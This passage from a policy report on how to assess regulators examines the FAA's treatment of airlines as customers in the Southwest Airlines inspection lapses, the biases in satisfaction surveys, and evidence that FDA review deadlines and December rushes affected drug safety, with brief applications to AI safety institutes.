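The growth duty illustrates the gap between having a legal duty and carrying it out. From 2017 onwards, anyone rating British law would have recorded that regulators had a duty to consider growth. Seven years later, the responsible department could not say which regulators had done so. The AI Act may turn out better, but a rating of its text would not have changed when the office gained the power to issue fines.

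The two ratings can also diverge in the other direction. Britain would lose marks for its law because the AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model, but the institute's testers might still be the best in the world. Combining the two ratings into one score would penalize the testers for lacking a power that Parliament never gave them, and might credit officials elsewhere for powers they have never used.

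## Satisfaction surveys of regulated firms: the aviation evidence

American regulators began surveying their "customers" as part of a wider reform of public services. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered the federal government to become "customer-driven" and to offer service equal to the best in business. The order defined a customer as a person or organisation "directly served" by an agency. It also required agencies to judge their managers partly by customer satisfaction.

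The definition suits a passport office, where the applicant is the person the service is for, but it fits a safety regulator poorly. Aviation inspectors deal directly with airlines, repair stations and pilots, but their job is to protect passengers, who never meet them. Regulators could not ignore the order, because a follow-up memorandum that Clinton issued in 1995, reprinted in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, expressly included services delivered by regulatory agencies.

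### The Customer Service Initiative

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its Customer Service Initiative in April 2003. In a fact sheet, the FAA (2003) said the programme built on efforts that had made the FAA the most improved agency in the 2002 American Customer Satisfaction Index, with a gain of nine points. Managers and supervisors received written guidance and training so that they would apply the rules the same way across the country. Customers gained the right to ask for a review of any inspector's decision without fear of retribution. Marion Blakey, then head of the FAA, told an industry audience that they could "buck it up" to field office managers, regional managers or Washington, according to AIN's *Blakey Boosts FSDO Consistency* (2008).

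It is reasonable for firms to want the same answer from every field office, and a right of appeal is a normal protection against arbitrary officials. But the new right was a check only on strict decisions, because airlines had no reason to appeal lenient ones and passengers never heard about them.

The training material also left out the passenger's perspective. AVweb reported that the FAA gave its employees a wallet card with questions to ask themselves, including whether they had considered "the customer and FAA perspectives" on an issue.

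### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

The initiative became notorious because of events at Southwest Airlines in 2007. Calvin Scovel, then Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, investigated them at Congress's request. He presented his findings in testimony in April 2008, *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, and in a report that June, *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines*.

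In 1988 a Boeing 737 belonging to Aloha Airlines lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, an order to check the fuselages of older 737s for cracks. Once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights, the airline had to inspect it every 4,500 flights. Southwest missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, which made 61,224 flights in violation of the directive over up to nine months. Scovel estimates that these flights carried six million passengers.

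The FAA had a chance to find the weakness earlier. Its inspectors were supposed to examine Southwest's system for complying with directives every five years, but had last done so in 1999. They had also gone at least five years without completing 20 other key inspections, and the database had no record of any earlier inspection for 14 of those. The June report describes the lapse correctly, but in April Scovel said all 21 inspections were overdue by at least five years. That was an overstatement, because inspections were allowed to be five years apart and one had come due less than two weeks before Southwest's disclosure.

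The events of March 2007 took nine days:

- **14 March:** Southwest discovers that it has missed the inspections.
- **15 March:** A Southwest representative tells the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, the official in charge of overseeing the airline's maintenance, that 100 aircraft may be affected. FAA rules require the airline to ground such aircraft at once and the inspector to make sure that it does. The inspector lets them fly, and encourages Southwest to report the violation through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which would spare it a penalty.
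- **19 March:** Southwest formally discloses the violation, puts the number of aircraft at 47 (later 46) and states that it now complies. The inspector knows that some of the aircraft are still flying.
- **22 March:** Another FAA inspector, visiting Chicago's Midway Airport, sees a mechanic repairing a crack in one of the disclosed aircraft. It had carried passengers the day before.
- **23 March:** Southwest says it has finished the inspections. Five aircraft had cracks.

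Between the first call to the FAA and the last of these dates, the aircraft carried about 145,000 passengers on 1,451 flights. Several landed repeatedly at airports where mechanics could have done the inspection. None of the aircraft broke up, so the FAA would have had a perfect score for the whole period if judged by a count of accidents.

The disclosure programme's rules should have prevented this, because they required the airline to stop the violation immediately and propose a comprehensive fix for its cause. Southwest's fix was to counsel its staff on reading directives properly and add one employee to the team. The principal inspector accepted it and did not need a manager's approval to close the case. In the about 15 months after December 2006, Southwest violated four directives a total of eight times. One of these violations came to light only because Scovel's staff asked the airline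 to check its figures.

The principal inspector later admitted to FAA investigators that letting the aircraft fly was wrong. The inspector's explanation was that grounding them would have had "negative consequences for the FAA".

### The complaint about an inspector

One of the FAA inspectors who reported these events had been worried about Southwest's compliance with directives since 2003 and had urged a full review in 2006. Shortly after this inspector raised concerns with management in 2007, the FAA received an anonymous complaint about the inspector. The local FAA office manager said the principal inspector had passed it on and attributed it to a Southwest representative. The complaint contained no specifics, and nobody ever substantiated it. The FAA nevertheless took the inspector off oversight duties for five months while it investigated, a step officials described as customary. It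 transferred the principal inspector, who had admitted letting the aircraft fly, to another office but never fully relieved that official of duties.

Something similar had happened at Northwest Airlines in 2005. An inspector warned that the airline had not properly trained the mechanics it hired to replace strikers. Northwest complained that the inspector was interfering with its operations, and FAA managers moved the inspector to a desk job. In the first two months of the strike, FAA inspectors had recorded 121 findings that replacement mechanics lacked the knowledge or ability to do the work or document it. The FAA's review team knew of the findings but looked only at training files.

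A complaint from an airline is like a satisfaction survey with one respondent. In both cases, managers acted on the firm's displeasure before they knew whether the inspector was right. An assessor who marks a regulator down for complaints against its inspectors encourages managers to do the same.

Scovel concluded that the FAA office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest. There had been plenty of warning. In 2005 a review found that the office had sent Southwest five letters of concern, which require no corrective action, when it should have begun enforcement. In 2006 one of the office's inspectors left and two weeks later became Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance, acting as the airline's liaison with former colleagues. FAA reviewers focused much of their effort on tensions between the office manager and the principal inspector, and recommended team-building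 exercises.

The Inspector General also thought that FAA management had encouraged staff to see airlines, rather than the flying public, as the main customer of oversight. Scovel traced this to ISO 9001, an international quality management standard that the FAA had adopted. The FAA had launched its initiative to meet one of the standard's main principles, customer satisfaction, but had neglected the requirement to keep checking whether its own processes worked.

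One of Scovel's eight recommendations was that the FAA name the flying public, in writing, as "a primary stakeholder and beneficiary" of its inspections. The FAA agreed, and sent its head of aviation safety around the regions to repeat the commitment. It refused to rotate supervising inspectors between airlines, estimating that rotating principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. It only partly accepted the recommendation for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns.

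### After the FAA dropped the word "customer"

In September 2009 the new FAA administrator, Randy Babbitt, announced that the agency would stop calling airlines customers. AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* (2009) reports that it would call them "stakeholders" instead, the word Scovel had wanted it to use for passengers. Babbitt also announced a new office for safety and whistleblower complaints. The Customer Service Initiative became the Consistency and Standardization Initiative, under which firms could still raise a decision with successively higher levels of the FAA (AviationPros, *FAA's Consistency and Standardization Initiative*).

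In *Department of Transportation Again Substantiates Failure of FAA Officials* (2010), the U.S. Office of Special Counsel announced a second confirmed case in which the FAA had knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying unsafe aircraft. Some of that conduct may have predated Babbitt's announcement, but the FAA's later failures came after it. The Department of Transportation (2022) found that FAA officials had knowingly let Southwest fly 88 second-hand aircraft before required inspections were complete. It also cited an audit in which the Inspector General concluded that the FAA had not effectively overseen the airline's systems for managing risk.

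The same whistleblowers alleged that the FAA, under Southwest's influence, had rushed its reports on dangerous incidents at three airports. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel told the President and Congress in *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022) that the reports were inadequate. Koenig (2022) reported in *Whistleblowers hit Southwest, FAA for lax safety practices* that the FAA cut short one investigation, of a damaged aircraft in Connecticut, even though it had found pilot error. Federal officials said that Southwest and its pilots' union had resisted some investigations and pushed to close them quickly.

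The Boeing 737 MAX raised similar concerns about a manufacturer. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's design and its concealment of information, and criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The committee found that some of these employees knew of potential safety problems and did not alert the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts when Boeing objected, in one case over how well the design protected the rudder cables from engine debris.

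### How much of this the customer idea explains

Bobby Boutris, one of the FAA inspectors who spoke out in 2008, came close to blaming all of this on the word "customer". The Washington Times (2008) reported that he directed much of his criticism at the customer service initiative. But the article describes the initiative as a scheme for reporting violations without penalty, which was the separate disclosure programme. The two are easy to confuse because both encouraged staff to treat airlines as partners.

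Scovel was more careful, writing that the definition of the customer "appears" to have had a pervasive and unintended bad effect. That caution was justified. Nobody has published satisfaction scores for the Southwest office, or evidence that the principal inspector acted to improve them. Some of the weaknesses were older than the initiative. Scovel's office had reported confused and inconsistent inspections in 2002. The initiative also applied to every office, so it cannot explain why performance varied widely between them. In 2005 the FAA office overseeing United had failed to complete 42% of its planned inspections, compared with 15% at the office overseeing US Airways.

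Individual conduct explains more of what happened at Southwest in March 2007. One FAA official broke a clear rule, and two others in the same office, with the same training, objected. Weak controls let the official's decision stand, because one signature was enough to accept and close a disclosure. The most distinctive problem at Boeing was delegation, whereas the FAA itself decided to let Southwest's aircraft fly. An engineer who certifies an employer's product has a conflict of interest whatever the regulator calls that employer.

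Treating airlines as customers probably did its damage by making lenient decisions easier to defend. The principal inspector expected grounding aircraft to cause trouble for the agency, and apparently expected less trouble from letting them fly. Staff have good reason to expect this when their agency invites airlines to challenge any decision, cites airlines' satisfaction as an achievement and removes inspectors when airlines complain. Changing the word "customer" in 2009 left most of those incentives in place. For anyone designing a scorecard, who can complain and what happens after a complaint matter more than vocabulary.

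### The case for cooperation

Defenders of the FAA's approach argue, with good reason, that inspectors can examine only a small part of what an airline does, and that an airline that expects a fine will keep quiet about its mistakes. The Southwest case supports them, since the airline found the missed inspections and told the regulator. The FAA office had not examined the relevant system for eight years, so without the disclosure it might have learned of the cracks much later, or from an accident. Scovel endorsed disclosure programmes in principle and said the answer was not to go back to relying mainly on penalties.

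The FAA's mistake was to give Southwest more than the programme offered. An airline that disclosed a problem was supposed to escape the fine, but it still had to ground the aircraft and fix the cause. Waiving fines encourages airlines to report problems, but letting these aircraft fly gained the FAA no information because Southwest had already told it about them.

The same reasoning applies to a case at Continental Airlines. A running engine sucked in and killed a mechanic while pilots were carrying out a maintenance procedure. The pilots reported the accident through a scheme that protects individual employees from punishment. Federal investigators examine every fatal accident anyway, so the FAA gained no information by offering the protection. Scovel agreed with the inspector who complained that such an accident did not belong in the scheme, though the FAA's guidance did not rule it out.

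An assessor can judge a disclosure programme by how often firms disclose something the regulator did not know, whether someone other than the firm checks the fix, and how often the same fault returns. The number of disclosures is a poor measure because it can rise either when firms become less safe or when they report problems more honestly.

After the scandal, the FAA audited airlines' compliance with its directives, and the results were also in its favor. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* gave an early figure of 99%, with four airlines still under investigation, and Babbitt announced a final figure of 98% in 2009. If these figures are roughly right, Southwest's failures were not typical, and the FAA's cooperative approach had not led to widespread violations. The FAA also acted on violations it found. In April 2008, American, Alaska and other airlines grounded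 hundreds of aircraft after the FAA found they had not properly followed a directive on wiring.

Still, 98% is less reassuring than it sounds. The audit's second phase required inspectors to check a tenth of the directives that applied to each airline. Suppose 200 directives apply and the airline has broken four, as many as Southwest broke, giving it a compliance rate of 98%. A random sample of 20 directives will miss all four violations about 65% of the time. The percentage also counts a missing signature the same as an uninspected fuselage. And although the FAA sent 12 people from outside the local office to examine Southwest, elsewhere it asked inspectors to audit the airlines they already oversaw, so an office that had grown too close to its airline would have been checking its own work.

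### How refusals lower a satisfaction score

Firms' opinions are still useful, because firms know better than anyone whether guidance is readable, whether staff answer the phone and whether two inspectors give contradictory instructions. But firms are also unhappy when the regulator refuses a request, and a single average satisfaction score mixes that unhappiness with their view of the service.

Suppose a regulator decides 100 applications. The 80 firms it approves rate it 4.2 out of 5 on average, and the 20 it refuses rate it 2.2. The overall score is (80 × 4.2 + 20 × 2.2) / 100 = 3.8. Next year the regulator receives the same mix of applications and refuses only 10. If approved and refused firms give the same ratings as before, the score rises to (90 × 4.2 + 10 × 2.2) / 100 = 4.0, although no firm has received better service.

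If r is the share of applications refused, the score in this example is 4.2 − 2r. Each additional refusal per 100 applications lowers the score by 0.02 points, whether or not the refusal was right. The simplest remedy is to publish the two groups' scores separately. Those scores are 4.2 and 2.2 in both years, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Ministers often want a single score. The assessor can safely provide one by fixing the weights in advance, for instance at 80% for approved firms and 20% for refused ones, and keeping them the same however many applications the regulator refuses. The table adds a regulator that refuses more applications but also improves its service, so that both groups rate it 0.2 points higher.

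| Regulator | Refused, of 100 | Score from approved firms | Score from refused firms | Simple average | Average with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Same service, fewer refusals | 10 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Better service, more refusals | 30 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The simple average rises for the regulator that refused less but not for the one that improved its service. With fixed weights, the average rises only for the one that improved its service.

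Separate scores for approved and refused firms can also mislead, because a change in the standard changes which firms are in each group. Suppose half of the 20 refused firms were borderline cases that rated the regulator 2.6, and the other half fell well short of the standard and rated it 1.8. If the regulator starts to approve the borderline firms, the refused group's score drops from 2.2 to 1.8 even though staff treat everyone as they did before. An assessor who sees such a drop should check a sample of the newly approved applications before concluding that staff are treating firms worse.

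Small groups also make the results less reliable. If the ratings of 20 refused firms have a standard deviation of one point, their average has a standard error of about 0.22, so a change of a few tenths from one year to the next may be chance. Combining several years of results reduces this error. Firms that withdrew their applications should be a separate group, since the regulator's staff may have told some of them that refusal was coming. The assessor should also publish each group's response rate and choose the firms to survey without the regulator's help.

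### Questions that a refused firm can answer fairly

The choice of survey questions matters as much as the arithmetic. The FAA's *Consistency and Standardization Initiative* (2009), a brochure for the renamed programme, is a good model for them. It promises considerate and respectful treatment, a clear explanation of requirements and decisions, a timely and complete response, and guidance on how to appeal without fear of retribution. A regulator can keep all of these promises even to a firm it refuses. A promise of a "pragmatic" or "proportionate" decision would be different, because a refused firm will usually think the decision was neither.

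Even good questions pick up some resentment. A firm that has just lost a year's work will probably mark the staff down for courtesy too. Questions about facts are harder to colour:

- Did the decision letter name the requirement that you had not met?
- Did two members of staff give you conflicting instructions?
- How many times did the regulator ask for a document that you had already sent?
- Did anyone tell you how to appeal?

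The assessor can check most of the answers against the file. Another option is to send the questions about service before the decision. Some firms will have guessed the result by then, but most of the disappointment will come later.

These surveys can also show when a regulator is needlessly strict. If refused firms often report that they never learned which requirement they had failed, the regulator may be refusing applications without good reasons. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which already publishes six indicators of opinion or awareness, could make these changes cheaply.

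A developer that has just received an alarming report about its model feels much like a refused applicant, even though an AI safety institute doesn't refuse applications. The assessor can therefore group the answers by how serious the institute's findings were. The assessor could usefully ask whether the developer could reproduce the finding from the report, whether the report arrived in time to act on, and whether the testers kept confidential material secure. Asking whether the institute is a "valued partner" invites the developer to reward lenient testing.

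### Asking the public, affected users and staff

Assessors can also survey the general public to find out whether people know the regulator exists and how to report a problem to it, but these surveys cannot show whether the regulator's decisions are sound. The 145,000 passengers on Southwest's uninspected aircraft, for example, would have had no complaints, because they could not see the cracks.

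People who use a product or are subject to it know more. For an AI tool in a hospital, these would include the radiologists who work with it and the patients whose scans it reads. An assessor could ask them whether they noticed the tool making mistakes, whether they reported any, and what the regulator did next. The survey should also include patients whose hospital lacks a tool because the regulator refused to approve it, since needless strictness harms them.

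The regulator's own staff are probably the most valuable group to survey. Nearly every early warning about Southwest came from inside the FAA, and staff had described the wider weakness years before. When Scovel's office interviewed FAA inspectors for its 2002 review, 71% said their training in the inspection system was inadequate. Over half said they did not understand questions on the checklists they had to use, and 83% of principal inspectors thought the data too poor to direct inspectors to the highest risks. Those answers reflected the FAA's condition more accurately than a nine-point gain in customer satisfaction the same year.

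Staff surveys can also include people to whom a regulator has delegated its work. The House committee's investigation of the 737 MAX revealed a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. A regulator that saw that figure and acted on it might have learned a good deal about its own system before either crash.

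Staff also have interests, and may exaggerate a shortage of resources to win a larger budget. They may also use a survey to pursue a quarrel, a risk in the Southwest office, which had split into two camps. Specific questions reduce the problem. An assessor might ask whether a manager has overruled a safety finding in the past year without giving written reasons, or whether the respondent knows of a colleague who suffered for raising a concern. The survey should also ask which checks add nothing to safety, so that it doesn't reward severity. An outside body should collect the answers and combine results from small offices so that managers can't work out who wrote what.

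Clinton's order had required agencies to survey their employees as well as their customers, but regulators today still often start by surveying businesses. In 2023 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) asked a sample of its business stakeholders to comment on its performance against the best-practice principles in the Australian government's Regulator Performance Guide, and published the findings. Testing a regulator against stated principles is better than asking firms whether they are satisfied. But the principles cover being guided by risk and data as well as collaboration and engagement, and a firm that sees only its own case cannot easily judge whether the regulator is pursuing the worst risks. A survey of businesses also leaves out consumers, whom the ACCC exists largely to protect.

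The commission could separate the answers of firms it had investigated or taken to court from those of firms it had only advised. Larger mergers in Australia have needed its approval since January 2026, so it could also separate the answers of firms whose mergers it approved from those of firms whose mergers it rejected. A second survey, of consumers who had reported a problem, would cover the people its enforcement is meant to protect.

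## Speed and volume targets: the drug approval evidence

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained mainly that it took too long to approve good drugs, and seldom that it rejected them. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, and researchers have argued about the law's effect on safety ever since.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

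Under the Act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA works to time limits that start when a firm submits a new drug. At first the limit was six months for a priority drug, meaning one that has no satisfactory alternative or significantly improves on existing treatments, and 12 months for a standard drug. The standard limit fell to 10 months after 1997. The FDA aims to decide nine in ten applications within the limit. A refusal counts as much as an approval, so this goal fails both the approve-all and the refuse-all check, as British licensing targets do.

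No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) points out. But Congress has to renew the Act every five years, and an FDA that missed its goals risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008).

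The FDA misses the goal whether it approves a drug one day late or a year late, so staff have much less reason to hurry once the date has passed.

### The pile-up before the deadline

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether review deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. For 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the hazard of approval in each month of review, which is the chance that a drug still waiting at the start of that month is approved during it. They adjusted for the number of FDA staff and for which of the 50 largest firms had applied.

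The table gives their hazards relative to a common baseline.

| Drugs | Two months before the limit | Month of the limit | Two months after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, before the Act (months 4, 6 and 8) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| Priority, 6-month limit | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, before the Act (months 10, 12 and 14) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Standard, 12-month limit | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
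| Standard, 10-month limit | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Approvals did not surge in months 6 or 12 before the Act, but afterwards they surged in the month of the deadline. When the deadline for standard drugs changed from 12 months to 10, the surge moved to month 10. This shift is the best evidence that the deadline changed the timing of approvals, because a general increase in the FDA's efficiency would not have made the surge move with the deadline.

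The drop after the limit is less clear. For priority drugs, the hazard was still 11.1 in month 7, and it rose back to 9.7 in month 9. Under the 10-month limit, the fall after the deadline was small enough to be due to chance. The sample contains only drugs that the FDA approved, so we cannot tell from it whether staff also rushed refusals to meet the deadline.

### Safety problems after approval

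A surge of decisions before a deadline is harmless if those decisions are as good as any others. To test whether they were, Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those approved in the month of the deadline or the month before with the rest. They adjusted for disease, year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the firm's experience.

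| Later event | Estimate for drugs approved in the last two months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning (the most severe kind on a US label) | Odds ratio 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds ratio 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, for any reason | Odds ratio 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Number of safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |

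The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide, especially for withdrawals, which are rare. The data suggest that drugs approved near the deadline were more likely to be withdrawn, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 5% of ordinary drugs later receive a boxed warning, their odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.27 gives odds of 0.172, or a probability of 14.7%, which is 2.9 times as high as 5%, not 3.27 times. The gap is wider for more common events. Starting from 30%, the same odds ratio gives 58%, which is less than double. Carpenter and colleagues mistakenly describe 3.27 as a ratio of probabilities. The error is small here because the events are uncommon, but an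 assessor who copied the wording into a scorecard for a more common problem could exaggerate it badly.

They suspect that the trouble arises in the last weeks of a review, when FDA staff settle the plan for managing known risks and the label, which sets out doses, warnings and who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush to finish labels. The deadlines may also have reduced outside advice. Drugs under the deadlines were significantly less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee of experts. Among drugs under the deadlines, those approved in the last two months also seemed less likely to go before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

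Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this mechanism directly. If they are right, many of the mistakes involved drugs that deserved approval, but with a lower dose or a clearer warning. An assessor who checks only whether the regulator should have approved the drug would miss these mistakes.

### The argument over the 2008 figures

Carpenter had already been in a public dispute about this. In March 2008, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, he reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a boxed warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, and the journal published a letter from FDA economists led by Clark Nardinelli.

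Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. He put the raw data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News reports corrected rates of 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. The correction cut the ratio between the rates from nearly 5 to 3, but the gap shrank only from 11 percentage points to 10. With so few drugs, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points.

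Correcting the list did not answer a more basic objection. A drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it is also more likely to cause problems later, even if nobody hurries. The adjustments for disease and novelty deal with part of this, but they can't account for a reviewer's doubts about particular trial results. Carpenter and colleagues gave a better answer in a supplementary comparison, which matched drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved after a similar time in review before the Act. The comparison supported their main result but is not conclusive, because medicine and safety monitoring changed a good deal between the two periods.

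FDA officials re-examined the question using the agency's internal database. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues examined 219 drugs submitted after November 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 30 had received new boxed warnings and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither outcome was related to when in the review period a drug was approved. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a new boxed warning. That is not necessarily a fault, because the officials consider more risk medically acceptable in drugs for more serious conditions, as Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials*.

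An analysis of only 11 withdrawals can easily miss a large difference, so the result on withdrawals is weak evidence. The finding on boxed warnings is stronger evidence. But other researchers, who included biological medicines as well as conventional drugs, found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent after approvals near the deadline (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). They also found that events were less than half as frequent when a review took under 200 days. The applications that raised the fewest doubts probably got the quickest reviews, but the pattern still suggests that a fast review is not dangerous in itself.

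Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before the Act and after it. This is reassuring about the Act as a whole, but it doesn't contradict Carpenter and colleagues, who compared drugs within the deadline era. Extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadline made some worse.

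Approving drugs close to the deadline probably led to more safety problems, but the size of the effect is uncertain. No one has cleanly separated the effect of rushed reviews from the effect of some drugs being harder to assess.

### December approvals

Regulators also rush when no official deadline requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied 3,312 American approvals and 4,871 from Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Smaller surges occurred at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States only, and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries only.

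The review clocks can't explain this, since they start on the day each firm applies. As far as Cohen and colleagues know, none of these regulators has an official quota for the calendar year, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that staff like to finish pending work before a natural break.

In the American and European data, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The European estimate is statistically strong, but the American one is significant only at the 10% level with the fullest controls. December drugs also did worse in years when a larger share of approvals fell in that month, as one would expect if staff were hurrying.

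Cohen and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and in the American data neither the disease treated nor market size explained the difference. Firms did not seem to time risky applications for a December decision. Drugs with a December review deadline had no more adverse effects than others, which suggests that the actual date of approval mattered.

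They also estimate the harm. The United States and Europe approve 77 drugs each December, with about 1,200 reported adverse effects per drug, so a 20% increase means some 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. These numbers are very rough, because a report records only a suspicion that a drug was to blame and many adverse effects are never reported.

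Hurried staff could finish their reviews just as quickly by refusing drugs, but Cohen and colleagues think staff lean towards approval because people informally judge regulators by how many drugs they approve. The FDA often cites that number when it asks Congress for its budget, while nobody can count the injuries that a refusal prevented. So a volume measure can encourage leniency even if no one has made it a target, and a minister who praises a record year for approvals adds to the pressure.

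They propose capping a regulator's monthly approvals at twice its recent monthly average, but this would delay sound drugs along with doubtful ones. Their other idea, a "holding tank", is better. Staff would take a second look in January at drugs approved in the rush, before those drugs go on sale. If the regulator published how many decisions or labels changed, it would also have a direct measure of the harm done by the rush.

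### The value of faster approval

The case for speed is strong. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and a patient with a fatal disease may not live another 14 months. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the Act saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the first two versions of the Act and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. By their estimates, the gain was at least three times the loss.

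In a later paper, Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $16.6 billion. Even the least favourable combination of these estimates leaves a small net benefit.

The estimate of harm is less certain than the word "most" suggests, because it relies on adverse event reports. Those reports implied 1,349 deaths from the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004. Epidemiologists who studied Californian patients estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal. The lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. Philipson's team assumed that each death meant 16 lost years of life, which would bring the total to roughly 627,000 years, twice their highest estimate of the whole Act's benefit.

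An FDA official dismissed the Vioxx estimate as the product of a model and its assumptions, and no one knows whether a slower FDA would have rejected the drug. But the example shows how one widely used product can dominate the total. The average number of problems per approval does not show this, so an assessor should also report problems weighted by the number of people exposed.

The Act both paid for more reviewers and set deadlines. The studies by Philipson and colleagues estimate the value of the resulting speed, much of which the extra reviewers could have produced on their own. Carpenter and colleagues studied the pile-up of decisions before the deadline, which extra reviewers don't explain. The Act could therefore have saved many lives even if the nine-in-ten goal made some decisions worse. A government could keep the funding and most of the speed while removing the sharp cutoff at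 the deadline.

### The 2027 renewal and priority vouchers

The current version of the Act expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published its proposed commitments for the following five years (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). Congress still has to pass the renewal, but a senior FDA official does not expect the midterm elections to interfere (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

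The proposal keeps the existing review times, as the trade body MichBio notes in *PDUFA VIII*. It would also let the FDA extend a deadline once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This may be the most useful change for safety, since staff with an unresolved question would no longer have to choose between rushing and missing the goal. The FDA should publish how often it extends deadlines and why, because staff could also use extensions to hide ordinary delay.

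The FDA would also give firms its comments on labelling one to two months before the deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomes this in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) because it reduces late surprises for firms. It might also help patients, if Carpenter and colleagues are right that rushing to meet the deadline makes labels worse.

The Chamber also makes a fair point about needless severity. It says the FDA initially rejects too many applications that it later approves, often because of problems at a factory rather than doubts about the drug. It adds that in 1992, 70% of new medicines reached another country before the United States, whereas about 70% now win approval in the United States first.

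It gives the median time to approval as 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority drugs. Since 2012 the clock for most new drugs has started after a 60-day filing period, so the limits, counted from submission, are also 12 and 8 months. The match suggests that decisions still bunch at the limits, though only the full distribution could confirm it. At an April 2026 meeting on the renewal, consumer groups said independent researchers needed access to data, according to minutes published by the FDA (2026). That access would let outsiders check whether decisions bunch at the limits.

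In June 2025 the FDA announced a national priority voucher, which aims to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. It is too early to judge the safety of drugs approved this way, since none was approved more than 18 months ago. In the analysis that included biological medicines, the median time from approval to a first safety event was 4.2 years. An evaluation of the vouchers after two years will capture nearly all of the gain in speed but only a small part of any harm. The FDA could prepare for a fairer test now by pairing each voucher drug with a similar drug reviewed on the normal schedule and following both for at least five years.

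### How to test for bunching

An assessor can apply the same methods to any regulator with a time limit. The first step is to plot how long each decision took, charting approvals, refusals and withdrawn applications separately. The share of decisions made on time can't replace the plot, as an example of two imaginary regulators with a 10-month limit shows.

| Regulator | Decided by month 6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 | Late | Share on time |
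|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 5 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 90% |

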